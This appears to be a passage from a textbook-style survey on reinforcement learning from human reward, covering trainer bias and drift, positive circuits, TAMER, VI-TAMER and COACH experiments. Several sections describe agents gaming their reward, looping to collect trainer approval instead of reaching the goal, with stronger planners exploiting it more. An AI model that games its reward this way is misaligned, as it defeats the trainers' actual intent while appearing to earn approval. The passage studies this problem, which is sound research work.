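A reward function gives the same action in the same state the same expected reward. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested whether people are this consistent when they have just watched a better or worse player. Across six experiments, 900 people recruited online each watched two recordings of agents playing Atari games and rated both from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). The second recording always showed a moderately skilled agent, while the first showed a beginner, an expert or another moderately skilled agent. The baseline was the ratings people gave a moderately skilled agent when they saw it first.

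In all three games tested (Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout), people rated the moderate agent higher after watching a beginner and lower after watching an expert. Psychologists call this a *contrast effect*. Practice with the rating scale can't explain it, because the ratings moved in opposite directions. Showing the score in Pong did not remove the effect, although the drop after watching an expert was no longer statistically significant. The effect was also not significant when the moderate agent had completed 80 per cent of its training, perhaps because viewers could hardly tell it from the expert.

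During training, trainers usually compare the agent's performance with its own earlier performance. As the agent improves, or after one unusually good game, a trainer may give lower ratings to play that would have pleased her before. This contrast may partly explain why trainers' ratings shifted in the live sessions that Ji and Chen analysed. The shift was clearest in tasks that required longer planning and exploration.

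Ramesh and colleagues also simulated how a rising standard would affect training. They trained agents on the games' own rewards, but multiplied each positive reward by a factor that shrank as the agent's best score rose. In the worst cases, in Breakout with a factor that fell exponentially, the average score dropped from 24.2 to 0.4 or less, a loss of about 98 per cent. But in Beam Rider, agents trained with a factor that fell linearly scored between 528 and 1,107, against 489 with accurate rewards. Either the scores varied a great deal between runs, or smaller rewards helped. Ramesh and colleagues chose the formulas themselves instead of fitting them to their participants' ratings, so the simulations show that a rising standard can ruin training, but not how often a real trainer's would.

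People also rate by different standards. In the eight-person study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, some participants put only a single run into one of the rating categories. A "good" from someone who rarely gives that rating is more informative than one from someone who gives it constantly, and an algorithm that pools their ratings loses this difference.

### Bias, noise and drift

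The evidence for these habits comes from small studies of simple tasks. The kitchen study had 18 participants, most of the other training experiments used games or a small grid, and even Cobot had only 15 users who gave feedback 50 times or more. The tendency towards approval has appeared in several tasks, so it is unlikely to result from one particular interface. No one knows how strong any of these habits would be in someone who trains a household robot for months.

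Each habit calls for a different remedy, depending on how the error behaves over time. The earlier formula for human reward needs a time index for this:

hₜ(s, a) = rₜ(s, a) + bₜ(s, a) + ε

As before, ε is noise and b is bias. *Drift* is a change during training in what the person wants (r) or in how her feedback misstates it (b).

| Habit | Assumption it breaks | Kind of error | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
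| Approving of mediocre behaviour | Zero separates good from bad | Bias | Correcting for the lean, or a learning objective that tolerates it |
| Rewarding the next action | Rewards refer to past actions | Bias | A separate signal for guidance |
| Rewarding Cobot for a reply that the algorithm wasn't training | Every reward concerns an action being learned | Mostly noise | More feedback |
| Judging by contrast with earlier play | The same action earns the same reward | Drift in b | Comparing ratings given close together |
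| Getting bored | The task objective stays fixed | Drift in r | Giving recent feedback more weight |
| Falling silent when satisfied | The amount of reward reflects performance | Drift in b | Judging success by something other than average reward |

Guidance counts as bias because the error recurs in the same place. If the robot always turns towards the shelf before it picks up the bowl, turning gets the credit every time. Cobot's misdirected rewards were less consistent. When a user rewarded Cobot for answering them, the algorithm credited whatever Cobot had last done on its own initiative. That could be any of its nine actions, so the errors should largely average out as feedback accumulates.

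Averaging a trainer's feedback doesn't correct for drift. Suppose she gives a move +1 throughout the first half of a session and −1 throughout the second. The average is zero, which doesn't match her opinion in either half. If her wishes have changed, the agent should discard the old feedback and follow the new. If she has only become stricter after watching some good games, the move is as good as before, and discarding the old ratings replaces a lenient standard with a harsh one. Ji and Chen's short comparison windows suit this second case. Both cases can produce exactly the same sequence of rewards, so the agent needs other evidence to tell them apart.

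## Why can maximising human reward keep an agent from its goal?

Trainers' generosity does little harm to a myopic agent, as long as the best action still earns the highest reward. It can do serious harm to an agent that adds up rewards far into the future. Such an agent collects approval on the way to the goal but none after reaching it, so it may earn more reward by never getting there.

### A loop that is worth more than the goal

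Suppose an agent has to go from state A through state B to reach a goal. The trainer gives it +1 for moving from A to B, −0.5 for moving from B back to A, and +10 for moving from B to the goal. Reaching the goal ends the *episode*, which is one complete attempt at the task. These rewards look sensible because the trainer rewards progress, penalises retreat, and gives the largest reward for success.

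But a lap from A to B and back earns 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and nothing limits the number of laps. A loop of actions that leads back to the same state and earns net positive reward each time round is a *positive circuit*. The first lap is worth 1 − 0.5γ, and each later lap counts γ² times as much as the one before, so the return from looping for ever is

L = 1 − 0.5γ + γ² − 0.5γ³ + … = (1 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²)

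The return from going straight to the goal is

F = 1 + 10γ

The two are equal when 10γ² + γ − 10.5 = 0, which gives γ ≈ 0.976. Above that value, an agent that maximises its return never finishes the task.

| Discount factor γ | Return from looping | Return from finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.95 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 25.4 | 10.9 |
| 0.999 | 250.4 | 11.0 |
| 1 | infinite | 11.0 |

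A larger reward for the goal only moves the threshold. At γ = 0.99 the trainer would have to raise the goal's reward from 10 to about 25, and at γ = 0.999 to about 250. At γ = 1 no reward is large enough. One lap before finishing raises the total from 11 to 11.5 and a second raises it to 12, so the agent can always earn more by taking another lap before it finishes.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named this the *positive circuits problem*. As a rule of thumb, a circuit with an average reward of r per step is worth about r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. In their example, an average of 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99 is worth about 50, which may be more than the trainer can give on the way to the goal.

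Suppose the corridor robot's trainer gives +1 for every move to the right and ignores moves to the left. The robot can earn half a point per step forever by alternating between cells A and B, while the three moves to the door earn 3 points at most. Punishing moves to the left would prevent this only if each punishment were at least as large as the reward for the move it undoes. Punishments would have to cancel rewards in the same way around every loop in the task. Most tasks have many loops, if only because an agent can often stay where it is by bumping into a wall. Knox and Stone suspect that rewarding in this way would be "severely unnatural" for a trainer.

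### How a constant bias changes the best policy

The same trouble arises with a trainer whose judgements are accurate except that she adds a constant c to all of them. If the agent takes T steps to finish, her generosity raises its return by

c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

Adding a constant bias c to every reward raises the return of a T-step episode by an amount that grows with T. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, a 19-step route to the goal gains about 17 and an endless loop gains 100. The bias changes the ranking of policies because the policy determines how long the episode lasts. At γ = 0 every action gains exactly 1, so the ranking does not change.

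A negative constant has the opposite effect and encourages the agent to finish quickly, like the programmed −1 per move in the corridor. The −1 works there because the door is the only way to end the episode. If the corridor also had a hole that ended the episode and was closer than the door, an agent losing a point for every step might get the most reward by falling into the hole.

### The bicycle that went in circles

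Programmers encountered positive circuits years before anyone connected them with human trainers. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had an agent learn to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, reports that when the agent received a bonus for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus indefinitely.

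Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a 20 × 20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and received a reward for reaching the bottom right, plus a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a direct route of about 40 moves earns bonuses worth roughly 33, while stepping right and left for ever earns about 50. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with the bonus reached the goal less and less efficiently as training went on.

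They also gave a bonus of this kind in a task where the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for as long as possible. It did much less damage there, because the agent can only keep collecting the bonus while the pole stays up. Positive circuits cause the most trouble in tasks that the agent is meant to finish. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses leave the agent's best behaviour unchanged, but a person who presses a key when she is pleased does not follow their formula.

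### Nineteen trainers in Mountain Car

Knox and Stone first looked for the problem in Mountain Car, using the recorded key presses of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on it. They fitted a reward model to each person's third session, froze it, and used it as the reward function for new agents that learned without a person present. Each agent learned for 4,000 episodes at one of 15 discount factors between 0 and 1. An episode stopped after 400 steps if the car was still in the valley, so 400 was the worst possible result.

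At γ = 1, all 19 reward models led to the worst possible result over the last 500 episodes, as did 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Yet all 19 yielded more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. For 16 models, every discount factor that produced the worst performance also produced more human reward than any that did not, and the other three broke this pattern only by small margins. The agents performed badly because they had learned to collect human reward, which they did best by staying in the valley.

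Knox and Stone watched the γ = 1 agents for five of the models, and each drove through roughly the same circuit of states until time ran out. Early in training, many of the agents had got out of the valley efficiently. After a period that varied with the trainer, their performance dropped to the minimum within a few hundred episodes. Testing them before the drop would have made the training look successful.

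A better algorithm would not have helped at γ = 1, because if a reward model contains a positive circuit, repeating it forever yields an infinite return, which no policy can beat. When γ is between 0 and 1, the result is less certain, because a different algorithm might have found policies with a higher return than these agents did.

Knox and Stone point out a more serious limitation: frozen reward models cannot capture changes in how people give reward. The 19 people had trained myopic agents. If they had been teaching a far-sighted agent, they might have seen it circling and changed how they rewarded it.

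### VI-TAMER and the grid world

To let trainers adapt, Knox and Stone needed a far-sighted agent that people could train live. It also had to come close to maximising its learning objective throughout the session. Otherwise they could not tell whether the agent failed because of its objective or only because it was slow.

They built VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's model of human reward with *value iteration*, a standard planning method. The agent has a complete map of the task and keeps an estimate V(s) of the best return it can get from each state s. It repeatedly makes the update

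V(s) ← maxₐ [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted human reward and s′ is the next state. It then takes the action for which the expression in brackets is largest. In the grid world, VI-TAMER updated all 30 cells every 20 milliseconds, about 40 times for each move of the robot. When a key press changed Ĥ, the plan caught up within a few moves.

The 42 online trainers taught the VI-TAMER agent to reach water, each at a randomly assigned discount factor. The shortest route took 19 moves. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or after 300 moves (about four minutes).

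Success fell steadily as the discount factor γ rose. Robots at γ = 0 were far more likely to reach the water all five times than robots at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) or γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). With only seven to ten trainers per group, the experiment is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. But because trainers were assigned to groups at random, the discount factor is a better explanation for the decline than differences between the trainers.

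Knox and Stone calculated the ratio of positive to negative reward for every trainer. In all five groups, every robot that never reached the water had received a higher ratio than every robot that did. The ratio separating failures from successes fell as γ rose, so less generous reward was enough to make a far-sighted robot fail. Failure is unlikely to have caused the approval, since one would expect people to punish a robot that keeps missing its goal. Some trainers of far-sighted robots evidently did turn to punishment, but too few did, or too late, for these robots to succeed as often as the short-sighted ones.

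Knox and Stone also searched the 42 reward models directly for loops, which is possible in a grid with 30 cells. They found at least one positive circuit in 35 models (83.3 per cent). All 28 trainers who gave mostly positive reward created a circuit, as did seven of the other 14. A preview in the 2014 article puts the share of models with a circuit at 86.6 per cent, which matches no whole number of trainers out of 42. The introduction to Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) puts it at 66.7 per cent, which is the share of trainers who gave mostly positive reward.

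This count means only that 35 of the models would keep an agent from the water at γ = 1, where even a tiny net gain from a lap is enough. Some of the circuits may have come from a small constant term in the models, which let a generous trainer slightly raise the predicted reward even for moves she had never seen. Circuits also did not always do harm. All ten trainers of robots at γ = 0 created one, but their group was the most successful because an agent at γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward, not the total over a lap.

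### Short-sighted learning and its price

The simplest remedy is therefore to keep γ low. In the example with states A and B, at γ = 0.75, finishing is worth 8.5 and looping only about 1.4. Earlier projects had kept γ low without giving this reason. Cobot used 0.7 and the kitchen robot 0.75, whereas programmers who write their own reward functions rarely go below 0.9. Knox and Stone were the first to notice this pattern, and they think generous trainers partly explain it.

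Myopic learning is also easier because it turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning, which fits a function to labelled examples and has better-developed tools.

The drawback of a myopic agent is that its trainer has to teach it which way to go in each part of the grid. A far-sighted agent with a map can work out a whole route from a simple reward rule, such as 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move. The trainer's feedback gives the myopic agent a policy but doesn't specify the goal, so if something blocks the route, she has to teach it a new one.

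An intermediate discount factor only softens this trade-off. On a 19-move route, the final reward has a weight of γ¹⁸ at the start, which is 0.83 at γ = 0.99, 0.15 at γ = 0.9 and less than 0.002 at γ = 0.7. An agent at γ = 0.7 is fairly safe from weak positive circuits, but at the start it gives the final reward almost no weight.

### Removing the penalty for finishing

An agent could safely look far ahead if finishing did not end its reward. One way to do this is to keep rewarding it after it finishes. In the A and B example at γ = 0.99, about 0.15 per step indefinitely would be enough to make the goal the better choice. Knox and Stone find this more natural than a reward of zero, since an animal that finishes one activity is usually free to gain something from another. They did not test it directly, though, because a related method avoids having to choose the size of this reward.

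That method is to present the task to the agent as *continuing*. When the robot reaches the water, it goes back to the start, and the agent's calculations treat this as an ordinary move. Rewards from the next attempt then count towards the return of the current one. In the example, reaching the goal now leads to A, so finishing again and again is worth

(1 + 10γ) / (1 − γ²)

against (1 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²) for looping. The denominators are the same, so finishing wins at any γ above 0 and below 1. At γ = 0.99 it is worth about 548, compared with 25.4 for the loop.

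In a task that never ends, a trainer who adds a constant c to every reward also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because every policy gains exactly c/(1 − γ). Uneven generosity can change the ranking. When γ is close to 1, the best policy in a continuing task is roughly the one with the highest average reward per step. If a trainer praises the first few moves heavily and then gives no feedback, a loop near the start could have a higher average than the whole trip to the goal.

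Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with 107 new trainers and a continuing version of the task, which has no end. This time the robots did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, though the group at γ = 0.99 did best. In that group, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within 300 moves, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1, 12 of 23 did, but that setting makes little sense for a continuing task because the sum of future rewards may not be finite. Knox and Stone describe the group at γ = 0.99 as the first agents to learn successfully from human reward while looking far ahead.

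The relationship between approval and success also changed. In the groups with γ of 0.9 or less, the robots that received proportionally more approval were now more successful, as one would naively expect. In the groups with γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, there was no significant relationship.

Comparing the two experiments is less reliable than comparing groups within either one, because Knox and Stone ran them at different times with different people. The groups at γ = 0 provide a partial check. The two versions of the task are identical for a myopic agent, so any difference between these groups must come from the trainers or from chance. The later group did somewhat worse, but not significantly (p = 0.29). If the later trainers were less skilful, the improvement at high γ is more impressive.

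### What the far-sighted robots learned

If myopic and far-sighted robots reach the water equally often, looking ahead needs another justification. Knox and Stone looked for one by changing the task after training. They tested only the robots that had reached the water five times in under 300 moves, and gave them 100 moves to find it again.

In one test, each robot started from each of ten cells off the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited. Of the 19 robots trained at a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten cells. Robots trained at lower discount factors did so less often. Robots with different discount factors may have explored these cells to different degrees during training, which could explain part of the difference.

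In the other test, Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route with an obstacle two cells below the goal. They set the predicted reward for moving into the obstacle to 0 because the trainer had never had a chance to give feedback on it. Nine of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 found another way to the water. One of 14 did at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1, but none did at the lower values.

The agents could plan a detour because they had a map, but a map helps only an agent that knows where its goal is. The nine successful robots must have learned something about the goal's location from their trainers' key presses, while ten others at the same discount factor learned too little. This is unsurprising, because many trainers said they rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, which can teach a route without identifying its destination. Even with a high discount factor, an agent can't learn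 the goal unless the trainer conveys it through rewards.

Knox and Stone suggest that this result could lead to an agent that learns from a person and ends up with a far better policy than that person had in mind. The tests don't show this, because the robots that got round the obstacle found a route that any of their trainers could have pointed out.

### When the agent cannot plan everywhere at once

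VI-TAMER can update every state 40 times per move because the task has only 30 states. In a larger task, the agent has to choose which states to update, and most algorithms concentrate on those near its current position. Sarsa and Q-learning do this too, because they update the states the agent visits.

Knox and Stone built a variant, aVI-TAMER, that plans in this way. Before each move, it simulates many sequences of up to 40 moves from the robot's current cell and updates only the states and actions in them. It chooses the sequences with a search method that had worked well in Go. Knox and Stone compared it with VI-TAMER in the continuing grid task, both at γ = 0.99, with about 20 trainers in each group.

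The new agent did much worse than VI-TAMER, even though both had the same learning objective and generous reward should do no harm in this version of the task. The median robot needed 250 moves to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER, and far fewer robots reached it ten times before the session ended (p = 0.0001).

Knox and Stone suspect that generosity causes trouble here in another way. All values start at zero. As the trainer gives approval, the cells around the robot acquire positive values, while cells it has not updated remain at zero. The robot therefore values the familiar area more than the rest of the grid, so it stays there and updates those cells even more. Praise for moves near the water might lead the robot to the goal, but the trainer can't give it because the robot never goes there.

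Another possible explanation is that aVI-TAMER did too little planning, since it made a median of 589 updates per move in the experiment while VI-TAMER made 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt this, because the number of possible sequences grows fourfold with each extra move, so four times as many updates would extend a full search by less than one move. They also replayed four training sessions through both planners with far more computation, and the local planner still left many distant cells at exactly zero. This supports their explanation, although four sessions is a small sample.

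With local planning, the continuing version no longer had a clear advantage over the episodic one on any of the three performance measures. But the continuing version may have made good behaviour more stable. Among robots that took the shortest possible route at least once in their first five attempts, four of 11 in the continuing version later relapsed into a worse route, compared with seven of nine in the episodic version. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

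Knox and Stone also reran the Mountain Car analysis with the same 19 frozen reward models, but removed the penalty for finishing by sending the car back to the start whenever it got out of the valley. The agents again learned with a form of Sarsa, which updates locally. They did better in this continuing version at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, and at γ = 0.99 they took an average of 153 fewer steps per episode. But the best results came at γ = 0.7, and performance was still poor above 0.9, where agents give more weight to distant rewards.

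Starting all the values high would make unexplored cells look attractive, which could draw the robot out of the familiar area. This technique is common in reinforcement learning, but Knox and Stone expect it to work badly with a human trainer. The robot would explore nearly everything, including moves she had just punished, and she would conclude that it wasn't listening. The reward model also changes with every key press. If the agent reset its values to the high starting point each time, it would lose what it had worked out, and if it set them high only once, the effect would soon wear off. Knox and Stone suggest starting from an estimate of the average reward instead, but they did not test this.

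Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for applications. For research, they consider far-sighted learning in continuing tasks more promising, provided someone finds a planner that works with generous trainers in large tasks.

### Adding a way to fail

All of these tasks had only one way to end, so a trainer could get an episodic agent to its goal by punishing everything it did. The robot, for example, would hurry to the water to stop the punishment. Designers could build this in by making every key press negative. Knox and Stone reject that solution because it assumes that every ending is a success and prevents the trainer from indicating which endings she wants.

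In their last experiment, Knox and Stone added a black pit closer to the start than the water. In the episodic version, falling into the pit ended the attempt. In the continuing version, it sent the robot back to the start, just as the water did. A robot that receives only punishment should head for the pit in the episodic version, since that is the quickest way to end the attempt. They tested both planners in both versions at γ = 0.99, with 14 to 16 trainers in each of the four groups.

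VI-TAMER in the continuing version again did best. It beat VI-TAMER in the episodic version on all three measures: how many robots reached the water ten times, how many attempts they completed, and how soon they first arrived. Its lead over the local planner was smaller than before and clearly significant only for the time to the first arrival. The local planner gained no clear advantage from the continuing version. Knox and Stone had expected it to gain one too, because the pit meant that trainers could no longer rely on punishment alone. The pit may have made the task easier in one respect, since a robot that wandered into it left the area around the start and received feedback on new cells.

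In the episodic version, the local planner unexpectedly did better than VI-TAMER, with significantly more robots reaching the water ten times (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone think it did better because it was worse at maximising human reward, which made it less likely to find the positive circuits that its trainers had created. In such a task, improving an agent's ability to maximise human reward can make it worse at what the trainer wants, because a more powerful planner finds these circuits more reliably.

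## Are people's rewards wrong, or does the agent misread them?

If better planning makes an agent worse at its task, it may be planning for the wrong goal. Suppose a dog owner gives her dog a biscuit for every step along the path to the house, to tell it that the step was right. A dog that understands this walks to the house and goes in, but a dog that only wants biscuits walks back and forth along the path, a positive circuit that keeps earning them. The owner would treat both dogs the same way, so one can argue that her feedback is fine and the second dog has misread it.

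The main objection to calling human reward flawed is that the agent may be misreading it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested this objection in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* by building two models of a learner and checking which one people's feedback suits.

### Two models of a learner

The *reward-maximising learner* is a standard reinforcement learning agent with the teacher's feedback f as its reward. At each time t it takes the action with the highest value,

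Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

where the maximum is over all the policies the learner could follow afterwards.

The *inferring learner* (Ho and colleagues call it "action-signaling") assumes that the teacher has a target policy π* in mind and treats feedback as evidence about it. After a history h of actions and feedback, Bayes' rule gives each candidate policy the probability

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

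P(π*) is the *prior*, the probability of the policy before any feedback. Each of the other factors is the probability of one piece of feedback if π* were the target. For each action, the learner then adds up the probabilities of all the policies that choose it, and takes the action that is most probably correct.

For feedback between −1 and 1, Ho and colleagues used

P(f | correct action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βf))
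P(f | wrong action) = 1 / (1 + exp(βf))

where β sets how much the learner relies on the feedback. Dividing one by the other gives exp(βf). With their value of β = 2, praise worth 0.5 is about 2.7 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one. A scolding worth −0.5 is evidence of the same strength in the other direction, and feedback of 0 changes nothing.

If all policies are equally probable at the start, these formulas reduce to choosing, in each state, the action with the highest total feedback so far. Feedback for later steps plays no part in the choice, so positive circuits do no harm. But a myopic agent that adds up the feedback for each action separately would make the same choices without any insight into the teacher's intentions. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report of some of the same data, acknowledge that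 the two models differ only if the maximiser cares about future feedback. The experiments can therefore show that people don't teach as if the learner were a far-sighted maximiser, but not whether they expect the learner to reason about their intentions.

The case for a learner that reasons about intentions is partly theoretical. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) imagine a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to earn praise, she has no reason to continue when he leaves, but she does if she takes the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile. They also imagine a toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing onto a chair, from which he could reach the counter and a knife. If he works out why she objected, he can learn to avoid the counter and the knife as well, without a separate punishment for each. Ho and colleagues concede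 that researchers have rarely tested these abilities with rewards and punishments. Much of the paper's evidence comes from studies of how children imitate adults.

### Rating one step at a time

In the experiments, a virtual dog had to reach a house in the corner of a nine-tile grid. The path ran up the left side and along the top, and a garden covered the other four tiles. The correct route was up, up, right, right.

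In Experiment 1a, Ho and colleagues analysed the feedback of 39 people recruited online. Each person watched 24 different dogs take a single step, which covered every possible move, and rated each step on a slider. The slider ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to treats (+1).

The researchers were particularly interested in one six-step circuit, in which the dog walks most of the way along the path, turns down through the garden and returns to the start. A teacher who rewards correct steps and punishes wrong ones gives four rewards and two punishments per lap. The participants' ratings for the six steps added up to +1.20 on average.

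Whether such a lap would tempt a dog depends on how unpleasant a scolding is compared with how pleasant praise is. Ho and colleagues asked the participants whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to getting neither. By these judgements, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one positive circuit. When calculated from the slider values with γ = 0.99, the number was 38.

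Participants' ratings created these circuits even though they averaged −0.03 over all moves, which is not significantly different from zero. Participants had to rate every possible mistake, including many that a half-trained dog would seldom make, so they had more to punish than most trainers do. Their ratings show that a teacher who rewards progress can create a positive circuit even if her rewards and punishments balance overall.

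The slider mixed shocks and treats, which sound like incentives, with scolding and praise, which sound like messages. Experiment 1b therefore gave 40 people a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a scale with only verbal feedback (harsh scolding to strong praise). The change in labels made no detectable difference, as 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group created a positive circuit. People apparently used physical feedback in much the same way as verbal feedback.

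### Teaching one dog over time

A teacher could remove the circuits by no longer rewarding intermediate steps once the dog has learned them. In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained a single dog over eight "days", and its behaviour was pre-programmed to improve regardless of what they did. It performed perfectly on days 6 and 7, then walked the six-step circuit on day 8. By then the rewards for intermediate steps had shrunk, but the circuit still earned +0.67 on average. According to the 2015 report, 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total.

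Experiment 2b gave 41 people more time to adjust, with seven perfect days in a row. Afterwards, the reward for the lap was +0.19, not significantly different from zero (95 per cent confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55). People still rewarded the intermediate steps, at an estimated 0.43 on a scale where praise counts as 0.5.

Ho and colleagues treat both results as support for the communication view, but 2b supports it less. After a week of good behaviour, the one circuit they tested no longer clearly earned a net positive reward. The shrinking rewards also don't fit very well with their idea of a learner who infers what rewards mean, since a correct step is just as correct on day 12 as on day 2.

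In Experiment 3a, Ho and colleagues had 180 people train dogs that actually learned. Each person was assigned one of six kinds of learner, of which four maximised reward and two inferred the target policy. Training lasted ten days of at most ten steps each, and the dogs moved at random 20 per cent of the time. In simulations, a teacher taught all six the task by rewarding them only for reaching the house along the path and punishing them for entering the garden or walking backwards. The reward-maximisers could therefore be taught within the experiment's limits.

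People taught all six learners to stay on the path, but only the inferring learners consistently went on to the house. The reward-maximising learners mostly stayed outside and collected rewards on the path, and the more capable ones did worst. Those that planned with a map of the grid reached the house less often than those that learned by trial and error. Those that started with high expectations of untried moves also reached it less often than those that didn't, as Knox and Stone had predicted for human trainers.

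The teachers of reward-maximising dogs cut the intermediate rewards no more than other teachers did, and they gave the planning dogs slightly more of them than the trial-and-error dogs. Two further experiments with 180 people each, one without random moves and one with a virtual four-year-old boy instead of a dog, also found that people taught inferring learners more successfully. Ten short days may not be long enough for people to notice what is going wrong and change their approach. Some of Knox and Stone's trainers did turn to punishment when their far-sighted robots kept missing the goal.

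### Rewarding the tile instead of the step

One result from Experiment 1a fits neither model. Ho and colleagues grouped the participants by how similar their ratings were. Fifteen had rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the inferring learner assumes. Another 16 had rewarded any step onto a path tile, even if the dog was walking away from the house. The other eight fell into several small groups. The 2015 analysis measured similarity differently and put 17 people in each large group, so the exact split is uncertain.

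Eleven of the 16 mentioned the house when asked beforehand what the dog should learn, so most had understood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or that they assumed the dog could already tell path tiles from garden tiles. A maximiser given such feedback would walk back and forth. An inferring learner would do little better, because the feedback would mark steps both towards the house and away from it as correct.

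Given the same task and instructions, about as many people judged the tile as judged the step. There is therefore no single correct way to read their feedback, which is a problem for the claim that people give good feedback and agents misread it.

Interpreting feedback in a way that suits one teacher can slow down learning from another. In Experiment 3, one of the two inferring learners considered only policies that would be best if each tile were worth −1, 0 or +1 to the teacher, which made it better suited to people who judge tiles. It learned more slowly than the other, which considered all policies, because it at first took the path tiles to be valuable in themselves.

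### COACH: feedback relative to the current policy

The shrinking rewards in Experiments 2a and 2b suggest another interpretation, that people may judge a step against the agent's usual behaviour. They would then praise improvement and lose interest in good behaviour once it becomes routine.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). The dog had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. They told three groups of online participants that earlier training had made the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, respectively. Each group then watched the dog walk to the goal three times. The first two walks matched the description the group had been given. The last was always "alright", meaning the dog avoided the forbidden cells but took a detour. Participants rated every step from −50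 to 50. The table gives their ratings for the first step of the last walk, which was the same in all three groups.

| First two walks | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the dog's step if it improved on its earlier behaviour and punished it otherwise. This shows that past behaviour can change the sign of the feedback, but not exactly what comparison people make. If people rated only change, a dog that carried on as before should have received about zero. Instead, it received clearly negative ratings, no better than those for a dog that had got worse. The paper does not report how many people took part.

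MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the *advantage function*,

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

where Q^π(s, a) is the action value under the current policy π, and V^π(s) is the expected return from following π straight away. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the agent would do on average.

Suppose three actions in some state have the values 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, V^π is about 1, so the middle action has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, V^π is about 3. The middle action then has an advantage of about −1, and the best action about 0. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers use the same pattern deliberately. They praise a clumsy first attempt, criticise the same behaviour later, and stop rewarding a habit once the animal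 has acquired it.

Their algorithm is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an *actor-critic* algorithm, one component (the actor) chooses actions while another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each step turned out than expected. COACH uses the trainer as the critic. The agent's policy π(s, a) gives the probability of each action and depends on adjustable parameters θ. After feedback f, the parameters change by

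Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where α sets the size of the change and the gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction that makes the action more probable. Dividing by π(s, a) prevents actions from gaining ground merely because the agent tries them often.

For example, suppose an agent has two actions, each with a preference score of 0, and an exponential ("softmax") formula converts these scores into probabilities of 0.5 each. With α = 1, feedback of +1 raises the chosen action's score by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5, so the chosen action's probability rises to 0.73. If that probability had already been 0.99, the same praise would hardly have changed it. Silence counts as f = 0 and leaves the policy unchanged.

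MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence under advantage feedback for a variant called E-COACH. The proof uses the fact that the advantage averages to zero over the agent's own choices, so the expected feedback for all later steps is zero. For an agent that habitually goes in circles, the expected feedback from another lap would therefore be zero.

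These results assume that the trainer knows the agent's policy, but she can only estimate it by watching. In Experiment 2a, people's estimates of the dog's ability each day had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. The correlation was only 0.44 for day-to-day improvement, which matters more if feedback is a response to change. People also don't follow the advantage function exactly. After seven perfect days, the advantage of a correct step is zero, but the participants in Experiment 2b still rewarded it.

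### How COACH differs from TAMER

TAMER learns to predict the number the trainer will give, while COACH uses that number to make the action more or less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Using many rapid rewards, they taught a TAMER agent to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The reward was much smaller than the agent had predicted, so its estimate for staying still fell below its estimate for driving forward. A COACH agent would have become more likely to stay still, because any positive feedback strengthens the action.

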